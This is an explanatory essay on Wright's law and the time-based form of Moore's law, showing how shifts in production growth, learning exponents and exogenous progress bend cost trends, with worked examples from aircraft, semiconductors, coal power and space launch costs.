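# Wright's law, input growth and bends in technology trends over time

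## Cost curves, time trends and what counts as a bend

Wright's law is the hypothesis that the unit cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. It is named after Theodore P. Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who published the relation for aircraft in 1936. Later researchers found that it fitted costs in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors, and forecasters now apply it to solar panels and other energy technologies. Under a rival rule, the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the volume of production. The two rules often fit past data about equally well, but when cumulative production starts to grow faster or slower, only Wright's law predicts a change in how fast costs fall each year.

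The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, found such a change in 1966 when it examined semiconductor prices. Its founder, Henderson, recalls in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the prices of some devices stayed constant in current dollars for long periods, so that only inflation lowered their real price, and then began a relatively steep and long decline. Dates and prices alone are consistent with two explanations. The device may have become easier to improve, so that each increase in output or effort brought a bigger saving than before. Or it may have stayed just as hard to improve, while manufacturers began to make far more of it each year. In the second case, the fast decline lasts only as long as output keeps growing at its new pace.

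### Wright's finding

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, he began studying in 1922 how the cost of an aircraft varies with the quantity built. He plotted cost, or one component of cost, against the sequence number of the aircraft. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, a case study of a wartime bomber plant, the plots fell steeply at first and then flattened, but they looked like straight lines when both axes were logarithmic. The samples were small, with one series covering fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40.

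The formula behind such a line is

cost = a × X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative production, meaning all the units made up to a given date, and a is the cost of the first unit. The power b is the learning exponent. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and it does so whether the doubling runs from 10 units to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

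The standard learning rate for aircraft labour is 20%, which corresponds to b = 0.322 because 2^(−0.322) is 0.80. In general, b = −log₂(1 − learning rate). Solar panels have a similar rate. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* cites a 20% fall in cost for every doubling of the number installed.

| Learning exponent b | Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings, as a share of the starting cost |
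|---|---|---|
| 0.152 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.322 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.415 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 0.472 | 27.9% | 3.8% |

Suppose the first aircraft of a model takes 100,000 hours of labour and the learning rate is 20%. The second then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the 1,024th about 10,700. Each doubling cuts the hours by the same percentage, but the first doubling required one more aircraft and the tenth required 512 more, so each additional aircraft reduces the hours by less than the one before.

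"Cost" is ambiguous here. Colasuonno reports that Wright stated the relation for the average labour cost of all the aircraft made so far, while J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, stated it for the labour cost of the latest aircraft. The difference has little effect on the exponent. If the average cost is a × X^(−b), the total cost is a × X^(1−b), and the cost of one more unit is close to (1 − b) × a × X^(−b). With b = 0.322, the latest unit costs about 68% of the average, and apart from the first few units the two lines are parallel on logarithmic axes.

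The record for Boeing's B-17 bomber is fuller than the data Wright had. The first five aircraft of the production version, which Boeing delivered in September 1941, took 142,837 direct labour hours each. By August 1944 the figure had fallen to 15,316. Mishina fitted the formula to 40 months of data and obtained an exponent of 0.472, which means that hours per aircraft fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative production. The formula fits well except in the last months, when Boeing cut back B-17 production to make room for a newer bomber and hours per aircraft rose again, reaching 21,357 in December 1944. With a positive exponent, the formula can't produce such a rise, because cumulative production never falls.

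Even Wright's own curve for total cost changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th unit, and he assumed that no major design changes occurred during construction. Two decades later Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, was still asking whether a straight line on logarithmic grids described airframe costs accurately. It therefore helps to distinguish an experience curve, which plots unit cost against cumulative production and can have any shape, from Wright's law, which is the hypothesis that the curve is a power law with a single exponent.

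The Boston Consulting Group introduced the name "experience curve" in 1966. Henderson wanted to distinguish the curve for a product's overall cost from the older "learning curve", which covered only direct labour and which he put at a fall of 10 to 15% per doubling. Both names imply a cause, but Wright himself listed several: workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes to disconcert them, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and that only one of his explanations is unambiguously a source of organisational learning. The others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. "Learning rate" and "learning exponent" are therefore best taken as names for the slope of a line.

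### Moore's observation and the law that grew from it

Gordon Moore wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) while directing research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. The paper is about the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest, a narrower subject than the law that bears his name. Adding components spreads the cost of a chip over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to be defective, and past some point the waste outweighs the saving. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

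Those figures imply a doubling roughly every year, the rate given in the 1965 article. Popular accounts, such as MIT News's, often give 18 months instead. The evidence for the figures was thin. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Moore also forecast that a component in 1970 would cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965, a fall of about 37% a year.

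The general form of Moore's law drops the chips and keeps the calendar. It is the hypothesis that the cost of a technology falls, or its performance rises, exponentially with time:

cost = c × (1 − m)^t

where t is the number of years since some starting date, c is the cost at that date and m is the fraction by which cost falls each year. Nothing in the formula refers to production, although Moore's original forecast did: he expected the cheapest circuit to reach 1,000 components provided that manufacturers could produce such circuits "in moderate quantities".

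### Two kinds of straight line

On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of each law shows where its straight line comes from. Wright's law becomes

log cost = log a − b × log X

This is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. The general form of Moore's law becomes

log cost = log c + t × log(1 − m)

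and here t appears as it stands, without a logarithm. The line is straight when the cost axis is logarithmic and the years are evenly spaced along an ordinary time axis.

A cost trend that is straight when plotted against cumulative production may not be straight when plotted against time, and vice versa. Redrawing an experience curve against time requires knowing how many units had been made by each year, because the curve's shape over time depends on how fast production accumulated. A well-known exception is that when cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, the two laws describe the same path, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) note in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. Much of the historical record is close to this case, which is one reason tests comparing the two laws have found so little difference between them.

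### Bends and jumps

A bend is a lasting change in the slope of a trend drawn on a logarithmic scale. A jump is a one-time change in level, after which the trend continues at its old slope. If a cost has been falling by 10% a year, and a new machine halves it overnight before the 10% annual decline resumes, the trend has jumped. The machine has delivered about six and a half years of progress at the old rate. If the annual decline instead changes permanently from 10% to 20%, the trend has bent. The jump gives the lower cost at first, but after about six years the bend does, and the gap then keeps widening on the logarithmic scale.

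AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden progress in 38 technology trends, also measured jumps by how many years early an advance arrived. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 units, has been growing by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

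The historical cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) include both jumps and bends. Nuclear weapons were a jump in the energy released per weight of explosive, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Book production in Western Europe bent shortly after the invention of printing, when its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Superconductors had both. A material that researchers found in 1987 raised the highest known superconducting temperature by 140 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7. That fourteenfold change is far too large to be explained by steady exponential growth, which adds more kelvin each year without bending.

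A single surprising data point cannot show whether progress has jumped ahead of its trend or the trend itself has bent. AI Impacts' working rule was to leave the expected rate of progress unchanged after one surprise and to start a new trend only after two in a row. Jumps and bends need different explanations, but writers on AI do not always distinguish them. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses "discontinuous" for both a sudden step in capability, which is a jump, and a sudden step in the rate at which capability grows, which is a bend.

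### What can bend a trend

An input is anything people put into improving a technology. In Wright's law the input is production, but research labour, money, data or computing power can replace it as X in the formula. Technical returns are the improvement gained per proportional increase in an input. For cost, they equal the learning exponent, so at b = 0.322, doubling the input cuts cost by 20%. An exogenous time trend is the part of the improvement that occurs over time regardless of how much anyone produces or invests in the technology. For example, an aircraft factory might benefit from better machine tools that another industry paid for. Mishina chose the B-17 partly because the programme was so short that progress in the wider society had little time to affect the results.

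All three fit in one expression:

cost = a × X^(−b) × (1 − m)^t

where m is now only the fraction that comes off each year regardless of X. Drawn against time, the cost trend will steepen if X starts to grow faster, if b rises, or if m rises. The plot of cost against the calendar looks the same in each case.

The direction of a bend is sometimes enough to rule out one explanation for it. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced the construction cost of American coal plants per kilowatt of capacity. It fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Under Wright's law, a slowdown in building could have flattened the decline but not reversed it, because the total capacity ever built never shrinks. McNerney and colleagues attribute the reversal at least in part to pollution controls, which made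 plants cleaner but more expensive.

In most bends, the trend continues in the same direction and only its speed changes, which makes it harder to tell whether input growth or technical returns changed. The natural first step is to plot cost against cumulative production instead of time. If faster growth in production caused the whole bend, this experience curve should stay straight through the date when the time trend bent.

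Henderson's consultants had the output data to do this for semiconductors. For some devices, inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 25% with each doubling of cumulative industry output. The devices whose prices stood still and then dropped did not follow that pattern, so growth in output cannot fully explain their price changes. This does not mean that their technical returns improved, because a price also includes the seller's margin. Manufacturers whose costs had been falling steadily could have kept the savings for years until a price war forced them to cut prices.

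## How a change in production growth bends a cost trend over time

Devendra Sahal explained in *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979) why Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law so often fit the same data. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, at a steady rate g, from a starting total X₀. After t years it is

X = X₀ × e^(g × t)

where e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Substituting this for X in Wright's law, cost = a × X^(−b), gives

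cost = a × X₀^(−b) × e^(−b × g × t)

Because a and X₀^(−b) are constant over time, cost falls exponentially at the rate b × g, which is the general form of Moore's law.

Sahal derived Wright's law from two exponential trends, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) recount in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. If cost falls exponentially with time t at a rate r, and cumulative production X grows exponentially at a rate g, eliminating t makes cost proportional to X^(−r/g). A technology whose cost depended only on time would therefore appear to follow Wright's law perfectly, provided its cumulative production grew exponentially. Ferioli and van der Zwaan (2009) reached the same equivalence for energy technologies in *Learning in Times of Change*.

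Solar panel prices have fallen at almost exactly the rate that Wright's law predicts from production growth. Lafond and colleagues estimated a learning exponent of 0.380 and a growth rate, g, of 0.318 for cumulative production, which together predict that prices fall at a rate of 0.1209 a year. The rate they measured from prices alone was 0.1213. Only a change in g can separate Wright's law from Moore's law, so more data of the same kind would not help.

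### Faster growth with the same exponent

For a product with a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.322. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year, g is 0.223 (because e^0.223 is 1.25) and b × g is 0.072, so cost falls by 6.9% a year. At 50% growth, cost falls by 12.2% a year. At 100% growth, cumulative production doubles every year, so cost falls by the full 20%. These three trends differ greatly in steepness when plotted against time, but all follow the same line when plotted against cumulative production, because faster growth only moves the product along that line more quickly.

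A manufacturer can quickly change the growth rate of its annual output, but the growth rate of its cumulative output takes years to adjust. For example, a factory that has made 400 units and makes another 100 this year adds 25% to its total. If annual output keeps growing by 25% a year, so does the total, with 125 units added to 500 next year and 156 added to 625 the year after. Now suppose annual output grows by 50% a year instead, starting next year.

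| Year | Output that year | Total at year's end | Growth of total | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 25.0% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 150 | 650 | 30.0% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 225 | 875 | 34.6% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 338 | 1,213 | 38.6% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 759 | 2,478 | 44.2% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 5,767 | 17,500 | 49.1% | 12.1% |

The old units hold the growth of the total back until the new ones swamp them. To see how long that takes, let h be the ratio of annual to cumulative production. In continuous time h is also the growth rate of cumulative production, since annual production is what gets added to the total. The top of the ratio grows at the new rate g₂ and the bottom grows at h, so h itself changes at the rate

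h × (g₂ − h)

When production growth increases from g₁ to g₂, the growth rate of cumulative production rises gradually from g₁ to g₂ and then stays there. Half of the resulting change in the cost trend's slope takes ln(1 + g₂/g₁)/g₂ years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a switch from 25% to 50% growth, g₁ is 0.223 and g₂ is 0.405, so half of the change takes about 2.6 years and ninety per cent takes about seven. The cause of a bend may therefore come several years before the cost trend visibly steepens.

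A one-time rise in output affects the cost trend sooner than a permanent change in growth does. Suppose the factory doubles its planned output for year 1, to 250 units, and then returns to 25% growth. Cost falls by 12.2% that year, 10.6% the next and 9.6% the year after, and the annual decline gradually returns to 6.9%. In the first two years, cost falls faster than at the factory whose growth changed permanently. Cumulative output eventually becomes twice what it would have been and cost 20% lower, so the trend shifts down over several years.

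Ordinary ups and downs in production have little effect on the growth of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues showed that if production growth varies randomly from year to year around an average rate g, the variance of cumulative production growth is only about tanh(g/2) times as large, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 25% growth, this cuts the typical fluctuation to about a third of its size. A boom or slump therefore has to be large or last for years before it can bend a cost trend through cumulative production.

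### When production stops growing

If the factory instead keeps making 100 units a year, its total after t years is 500 + 100t and grows at a rate of 1/(t + 5), which shrinks roughly as 1/t. Cost falls by 5.7% in the first year, 2.2% in the tenth and 1.3% in the twentieth. Each doubling of the total still cuts cost by 20%, but takes longer than the one before. Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings, which happen in less than ten years at 25% growth and in 38 years at constant output.

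Satellites are a real example of the two laws diverging in this way, though for lifespan rather than cost. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) plots the average lifespan of satellites against the year in which they stopped operating or left orbit. The number that did so each year rose quickly and then levelled off. The fitted Moore's law curve still doubles lifespan about every 12 years. The Wright's law curve has an exponent of 1.04, so with a constant number of satellites a year it rises almost linearly, and the two forecasts diverge steadily. For spacecraft sent to other bodies in the solar system, the two laws fitted the past data almost equally well.

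Berleant and colleagues argue that exponential progress will become unambiguous once space is an independent commercial sector and production volumes take off. Sahal's identity supports the conditional part of that argument, that clear exponential progress will follow if production takes off. Their lifespan data are weaker support, because they date satellites by the end of their lives, so the longest possible lifespan rises with the date. A satellite that failed in 1965 cannot have lasted more than eight years, since the first was launched in 1957.

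### Adding progress that comes with the calendar

With an exogenous time trend included, cost = a × X^(−b) × (1 − m)^t, and the rate at which cost falls is

d + b × g

where d is −ln(1 − m), which is close to m when m is small. This is the mixed model. A change in g, b or d bends the trend, and so can a change in what is being measured. A transistor on a modern chip, as Nagy and colleagues point out, may perform quite differently from the separate component that went by the same name.

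Estimating b and d separately is hard when production grows steadily, because cumulative production and time rise together and a regression can't separate their effects. Nagy and colleagues tried the mixed model, which the economist William Nordhaus had proposed, but dropped it from their main comparison because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well. American war production rose and fell abruptly, which makes the two effects easier to separate. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used data from this period in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* and concluded that experience and exogenous progress mattered about equally.

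An analyst who fits Wright's law without d to a steadily growing technology will find an exponent of b + d/g, which can be very large if production grows slowly. Milk is an extreme example in the data of Lafond and colleagues, where a measure of performance stands in for cost. It improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7%, and the fitted exponent is 2.59. Taken literally, that exponent means that cost would fall by 83% the next time cumulative production doubled.

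The same formula shows what happens when production growth changes. The three products below all had 25% annual growth, costs falling by 6.9% a year and an apparent learning rate of 20%. They differ only in what caused costs to fall. Growth then rises to 50%, and the last two columns give the values after the lag has passed.

| Cause of the fall in cost | Annual fall at 25% growth | Annual fall at 50% growth | Apparent learning rate at 50% growth |
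|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 20% |
| Half production, half calendar | 6.9% | 9.6% | 15.9% |
| Calendar only | 6.9% | 6.9% | 11.6% |

In the middle row, faster production growth steepens the cost trend over time and flattens the experience curve. If the experience curve had steepened instead, faster growth could not fully explain the steeper cost trend.

### Replotting against cumulative production

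If input growth caused a bend in the trend over time, the experience curve should stay straight through it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) give a clear example in the working-paper version of their wartime study. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output had dropped dramatically by the following spring and never regained its peak. The labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously, and it followed an approximately straight line with a single exponent when plotted against cumulative production, through the boom and the slump.

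A straight line like this means that no change in b or d is needed to explain the bend, but it does not establish that production caused the savings. Lower prices can also raise sales, in which case falling costs drive production. If production growth never changed, the line also can't distinguish an effect of production from a trend that depends only on time, because under steady growth both give a straight line on this plot.

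Curved lines need just as much care, because missing early production can bend them. Suppose records for the factory above begin only after its first 400 units. In the second recorded year, at 25% growth, the recorded total rises from 100 to 225 while cost falls by 6.9%, which gives an apparent learning rate of about 6%. As the missing units become a smaller share of the total, the apparent rate climbs towards the true 20%. The plot therefore starts flat and then steepens, even though nothing about the technology has changed. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing total by dividing the first recorded year's output by its average annual growth rate. For the factory, this gives the right answer, 100/0.25 = 400, but the method assumes that production grew at the same rate before the records began as it did afterwards. That assumption would have been poor for wartime products, so Lafond,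 Greenwald and Farmer used historical production statistics instead.

The choice of unit for cumulative production also matters. According to Jonathan's Space Pages, an online catalogue of spaceflight, 321 launches reached orbit in 2025, adding 5.0% to the all-time total. That year's payloads added 7.9% to the total weight of payloads launched, based on figures in the site's *Satellite statistics*, and 22% to their total number. An analyst could use launches, payload weight or payload count, and each would give a different learning exponent for the same fall in cost.

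### The cost of reaching orbit

The trend in launch costs has bent at least twice. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) assembled data on 4,405 launches and estimated the average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit, in 2024 dollars. The cost fell from $87,023 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s, rose slightly, stayed broadly flat until the early 1990s and then fell again, reaching $3,868 in 2025.

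Slower growth in launches explains part of the long flat stretch. The 1970s had 1,231 launches, more than any other decade up to 2021, according to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021). Launches per decade had stopped growing, so doublings of the cumulative number became rarer, and costs did not fall to the roughly $2,200 per kilogram that most experts in the early 1970s expected within a few years. But since no earlier decade had as many launches, the cumulative number must have at least nearly doubled during the 1970s. At the 17% learning rate that Terzi and Nicoli estimate for the Cold War, costs should still have fallen noticeably. They attribute the slight rise in costs to a change in which rockets were flying, after the end of the Apollo programme and its very large Saturn V rocket.

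Over the whole period, cost fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload, which Terzi and Nicoli measure by the capacity of the rockets launched. Wright's law fits slightly better than a steady annual decline, but the trend still bends when cost is plotted against cumulative payload. The learning rate was 17% during the Cold War and about 44% after it, and a statistical test puts the change in slope at 2010, the year SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket. Annual payload grew by an average of only 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31% a year from 2020. Most of the acceleration in launching therefore came well after the cost trend had steepened, so input growth can't be the main cause of the 2010 bend.

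When cumulative payload grows slowly, even a modest exogenous trend inflates the apparent exponent, so its rise doesn't show that launch providers became three times better at learning from experience. If cumulative payload had grown by 5% a year after the Cold War and the true learning rate had stayed at 17%, exogenous progress of less than 3% a year would have been enough to produce an apparent learning rate of 44%.

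The mix of rockets also affects average cost. Terzi and Nicoli split the fall in average cost into savings within each rocket family and savings from moving payload to cheaper families. Before 1995, the whole decline came from moving payload, while costs within families rose. Since then, both have contributed, but the move to cheaper rockets has still contributed more. Within a family, cost fell by only about 6% per doubling, or 8% after the Cold War. The industry's learning curve therefore looks steeper partly because the mix of rockets changed.

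Customers have not necessarily seen these savings. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes a study of NASA's records by agency analyst Moon J. Kim, who found that the inflation-adjusted price NASA paid for a launch service rose by about 2.8% a year from 1996 to 2024. Kim blames limited competition. These prices are per launch, not per kilogram, so they don't contradict the fall in average cost, but a researcher who had only NASA's bills would see a rising trend.

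Forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on which cause the forecasters assume. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google study of data centres in orbit, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) hold the learning rate fixed at 20% and vary the amount launched. If SpaceX launches another 370,000 tonnes by about 2035, its price falls to $200 per kilogram. With 104,000 tonnes, 72% less, the price is only $300. The arithmetic is right, but the curve starts from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy, at about $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched. SpaceX carries roughly 75% of the world's payload, which in 2025 alone came to some 2,400 tonnes, so by this curve its price should already be below $1,000. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the current price on a Falcon 9 as $3,600 and acknowledge that the result is highly sensitive to the starting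 point.

Terzi and Nicoli assume instead that the steeper exponent since 2010 will last. In their central forecast, annual payload grows by 13.3% a year and cost falls to $1,600 per kilogram in 2030. Even if cumulative payload also grew by 13.3% a year, their long-run learning rate of 21.2% would give a cost of about $3,100. Most of the forecast fall therefore comes from the steeper exponent. If that exponent reflects payload moving to cheaper rockets, it will be hard to sustain because SpaceX already carries three-quarters of the total. The exception would be if payload could move again, to a still cheaper rocket such as SpaceX's Starship.

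## Why cost might fall with accumulated effort

Wright's law describes how cost falls but doesn't explain why. Forecasters need an explanation to judge whether the learning exponent will hold when production speeds up. The best-known one comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). In the growth models of his time, technology improved exogenously as time passed. Arrow objected that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and are no use as policy variables, because governments can't control the passage of time.

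Arrow proposed that productivity rises with experience. According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating familiar ones. He was also impressed by Wright's aircraft data, in which the labour needed for the Nth airframe seemed to fall as N^(−1/3), a learning rate of 20.6%. He also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by almost 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. But Arrow measured experience by cumulative investment, which fits Horndal badly. An exogenous time trend would also produce the same steady annual gain.

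Wright's formula counts every aircraft as experience, even the thousandth identical one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn little from repetition. Mishina looked for the source of the savings at Boeing's B-17 plant and found that parts fitted together with less rework and crews worked on more sections of each aircraft at once. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. The dexterity of individual workers does not explain the savings, because many skilled men had enlisted or become supervisors, and the plant reached its peak efficiency with a workforce that had mostly been in factory jobs for only a year or two. Boeing also did not keep enlarging the factory, which it had equipped for 75 aircraft a month and which delivered 362 in March 1944.

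Mishina then compared cumulative output with another measure of experience, the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. In a regression on both measures, plus current output and capital per worker, the exponent on record output was 0.444 and the exponent on cumulative output was 0.052, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that is right, learning occurs while a plant is raising output to new highs and stops when output levels off, even though cumulative production keeps growing. The result depends heavily on the last months of the programme, when the switch to a newer bomber may have hidden some learning.

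Thompson (2010) concludes in *Learning by Doing*, a review of the wider literature, that long-running productivity growth generally involves something other than passive learning. Solow (1997), in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, combines Arrow's smooth improvement with a separate process of discrete innovations, which can make a cost trend jump.

### Search by trial and error

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, showed that a power law can arise even if nobody becomes better at finding improvements. In his model, a manufacturer tries methods at random from a fixed population and keeps the cheapest found so far.

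Suppose each trial is equally likely to give any cost between 0 and 1. Three trials divide that range into four gaps with the same average length, so the lowest cost is 1/4 on average. After t trials,

expected best cost = 1/(t + 1)

| Trials | Expected best cost | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | |
| 2 | 0.333 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.200 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.111 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.059 | 47% |
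| 32 | 0.030 | 48% |

The fall in cost per doubling starts below 50% and rises toward that limit, which corresponds to a learning exponent of 1. An experience curve can therefore steepen early in a product's life even if the manufacturer keeps searching the same possibilities in the same way.

At a cost of 0.10, one trial in ten finds something cheaper. A successful trial halves the cost on average, to 0.05, and from there only one trial in twenty succeeds. Each success cuts the cost by the same average percentage but doubles the wait for the next one, which produces the power law. On average, the first 100 trials bring about 5.2 improvements, and the next 900 bring only 2.3 more.

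Most products improve more slowly than this, which the model can represent by making cheap methods rarer. If the chance that a trial finds a method costing less than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small, the learning exponent is 1/γ. With γ = 3, halving the cost makes further improvement one-eighth as likely per trial, so each halving takes eight times as many trials as before. An eightfold increase is three doublings, which gives a learning rate of 20.6%, the same as Arrow's figure for aircraft. In this model, technical returns depend on how quickly better methods become scarce as cost falls.

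A fixed population of methods also implies an end to progress. If the cheapest possible method costs 0.10 instead of zero, the expected best cost is 0.19 after nine trials and 0.109 after 99, and further search gains almost nothing. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, had already suggested that progress could continue if basic research shifts the distribution that applied researchers search. With constant effort on both, the long-run rate of progress depends on basic knowledge, while the amount of applied research determines how far practice lags behind. A permanent increase in applied research alone would narrow that gap once, so the long-run trend would jump to a new level without bending.

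### Products with interdependent parts

Real products have many parts, and a cheaper version of one can raise the cost of another. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extended Muth's model to this case. In each trial, an engineer picks one component at random and draws new costs for it and for the components that depend on it, d components in all. The engineer keeps the change only if the group's total cost falls.

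Take a group of two, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If their combined cost is C, and C is no more than 1, the chance that two new draws add up to less is C²/2. That chance is 2% at a combined cost of 0.2 and 0.5% at 0.1, so halving the cost makes success four times rarer. In a group of three it becomes eight times rarer. When every group has the same size,

b = 1/(γ × d)

A γ × d of 1 gives a learning rate of 50%, 2 gives 29%, 3 gives 21% and 4 gives 16%. The total number of components affects how long the curve takes to straighten but not its eventual slope.

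A learning rate near 20% is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of a design's structure, because it could come from independent parts that are hard to improve (γ = 3, d = 1) or from parts that are easier to improve but affect each other in threes (γ = 1, d = 3). McNerney and colleagues suggest measuring d from engineers' charts of the dependencies between parts and comparing it with historical exponents. They acknowledge that γ is hard to measure independently, so the test would need many technologies and the assumption that differences in γ average out.

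Some parts of a product may be much harder to improve than others. As the rest become cheap, these bottlenecks account for most of the cost and determine the long-run exponent. In simulations of seven-part products, cost fell fairly steadily for a design with four equally bad bottlenecks, while a design with a single bottleneck had long flat periods followed by sudden large falls. After such a fall, cost could decline faster for a while, at a rate limited by the next-slowest part. A cost series can therefore appear to bend even when the design, the difficulty of improving its parts and the pace of trials stay the same.

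A redesign that lets engineers change one part without disturbing others would lower d and raise the exponent, which is a real improvement in technical returns. But the model keeps the network of dependencies fixed, and its engineers learn nothing from failed trials. People who know the technology should do better than random search.

In both models, cost depends on the number of trials, not the number of units made. Wright's law follows if trials grow in proportion to production. Trials can also come from investment or research. If a company runs the same number of trials every year, progress slows, just as it does under Wright's law when output stops growing.

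### Economies of scale and expected sales

Cumulative production may predict cost well because it tends to rise with something else. Goddard (1982), in *Debunking the Learning Curve*, attributed cost reductions in the American integrated circuit industry to annual production. In his account, growing demand provides both the opportunity and the money for mechanisation and larger batches. If cumulative production X grows at a steady rate g, annual production q equals g × X, so Wright's law becomes

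cost = a × g^b × q^(−b)

Nagy and colleagues turned Goddard's argument into a law of pure scale, in which cost depends only on annual production. When output grows at a steady rate, Wright's law also makes cost a power of annual production, with the same exponent. As with Moore's law, only a change in growth can separate the two hypotheses. With b = 0.322, an increase in output growth from 25% to 50% a year would, under the scale law, steepen the annual fall in cost from 6.9% to 12.2% immediately, without the lag that Wright's law implies. Cost would stop falling if output levelled off, and would rise by 25% if output halved.

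American coal plants give a rough idea of how much scale can contribute. In their history of coal power, McNerney and colleagues combined the growth in the size of generating units with an earlier estimate of how size affects construction cost. Larger units alone would have cut the cost per kilowatt by 41.5% between 1908 and 1970. The actual fall was 79.5%, so unit size would account for about a third of the decline on a logarithmic scale. The estimate relies on units built from 1960 to 1980, and the size effect varied widely, even changing sign, when the analysts grouped plants differently.

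Healey removed the effect of unit size from the learning rates of several energy supply technologies and found that the rates fell substantially. Defence cost analysts sometimes add the rate of production to their learning curves for the same reason, but Ahern and Ritschel (2025) note that few empirical studies of this cover defence programmes.

Research spending may also explain why cost falls with accumulated effort. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, and used its cost and research records to explain why some costs fell faster than others. Cost was most strongly related to production experience for chemicals on which the company had taken specific initiatives, particularly research into better production processes. Production experience generally had not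 prompted or guided that research.

Past output mattered because it was related to expected future output. Suppose a project costs $500,000 and would save $1 per kilogram. It loses money if the company sells 100,000 kilograms and pays for itself ten times over if it sells five million. Managers therefore choose projects for products they expect to sell in large quantities, which tend to be products they have already made in large quantities. The resulting experience curve can look just like one produced by learning by doing. The records come from a single company, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is.

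### Why commodities need not learn

These mechanisms apply to costs that better methods or larger factories can reduce. A product may also contain a raw material whose price is set by a market. In the United States, coal prices fluctuated from 1882 to 2006 without a long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues explain this with a standard argument from finance. If traders knew that coal was about to become much more expensive, they would buy and hoard it, raising the price at once. They would sell if they knew it was about to become much cheaper. This trading should remove large predictable price changes, leaving something close to a random walk.

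The argument is still compatible with slow trends that are not worth trading on, and better mining methods may have offset growing scarcity. A statistical test did not reject a random walk, but the estimates are also consistent with a price that slowly returns to an average.

The cost of coal-fired electricity fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. More efficient plants, which needed less coal for each unit of electricity, accounted for 55% of the fall. Fuller use of the plants contributed 26% and cheaper construction 12%. Average efficiency rose from below 3% in the earliest plants to 32–34% by about 1960, then stopped improving. After that, the cost of fuel largely followed the price of coal, rising by 70% between 1970 and 1974. Even if construction became cheaper again, the electricity could not cost less than the coal needed to generate it, and the price of coal fluctuates.

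A floor like this flattens an experience curve. Suppose half of a product's cost is a raw material with a constant price and the other half has a learning rate of 20%. The first doubling of cumulative production cuts the total cost by 10%, but the sixth cuts it by only 4.9%. The improvable part still gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, but it makes up a smaller share of the total, so faster production growth lowers the total less than it once did.

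### What faster production growth would change

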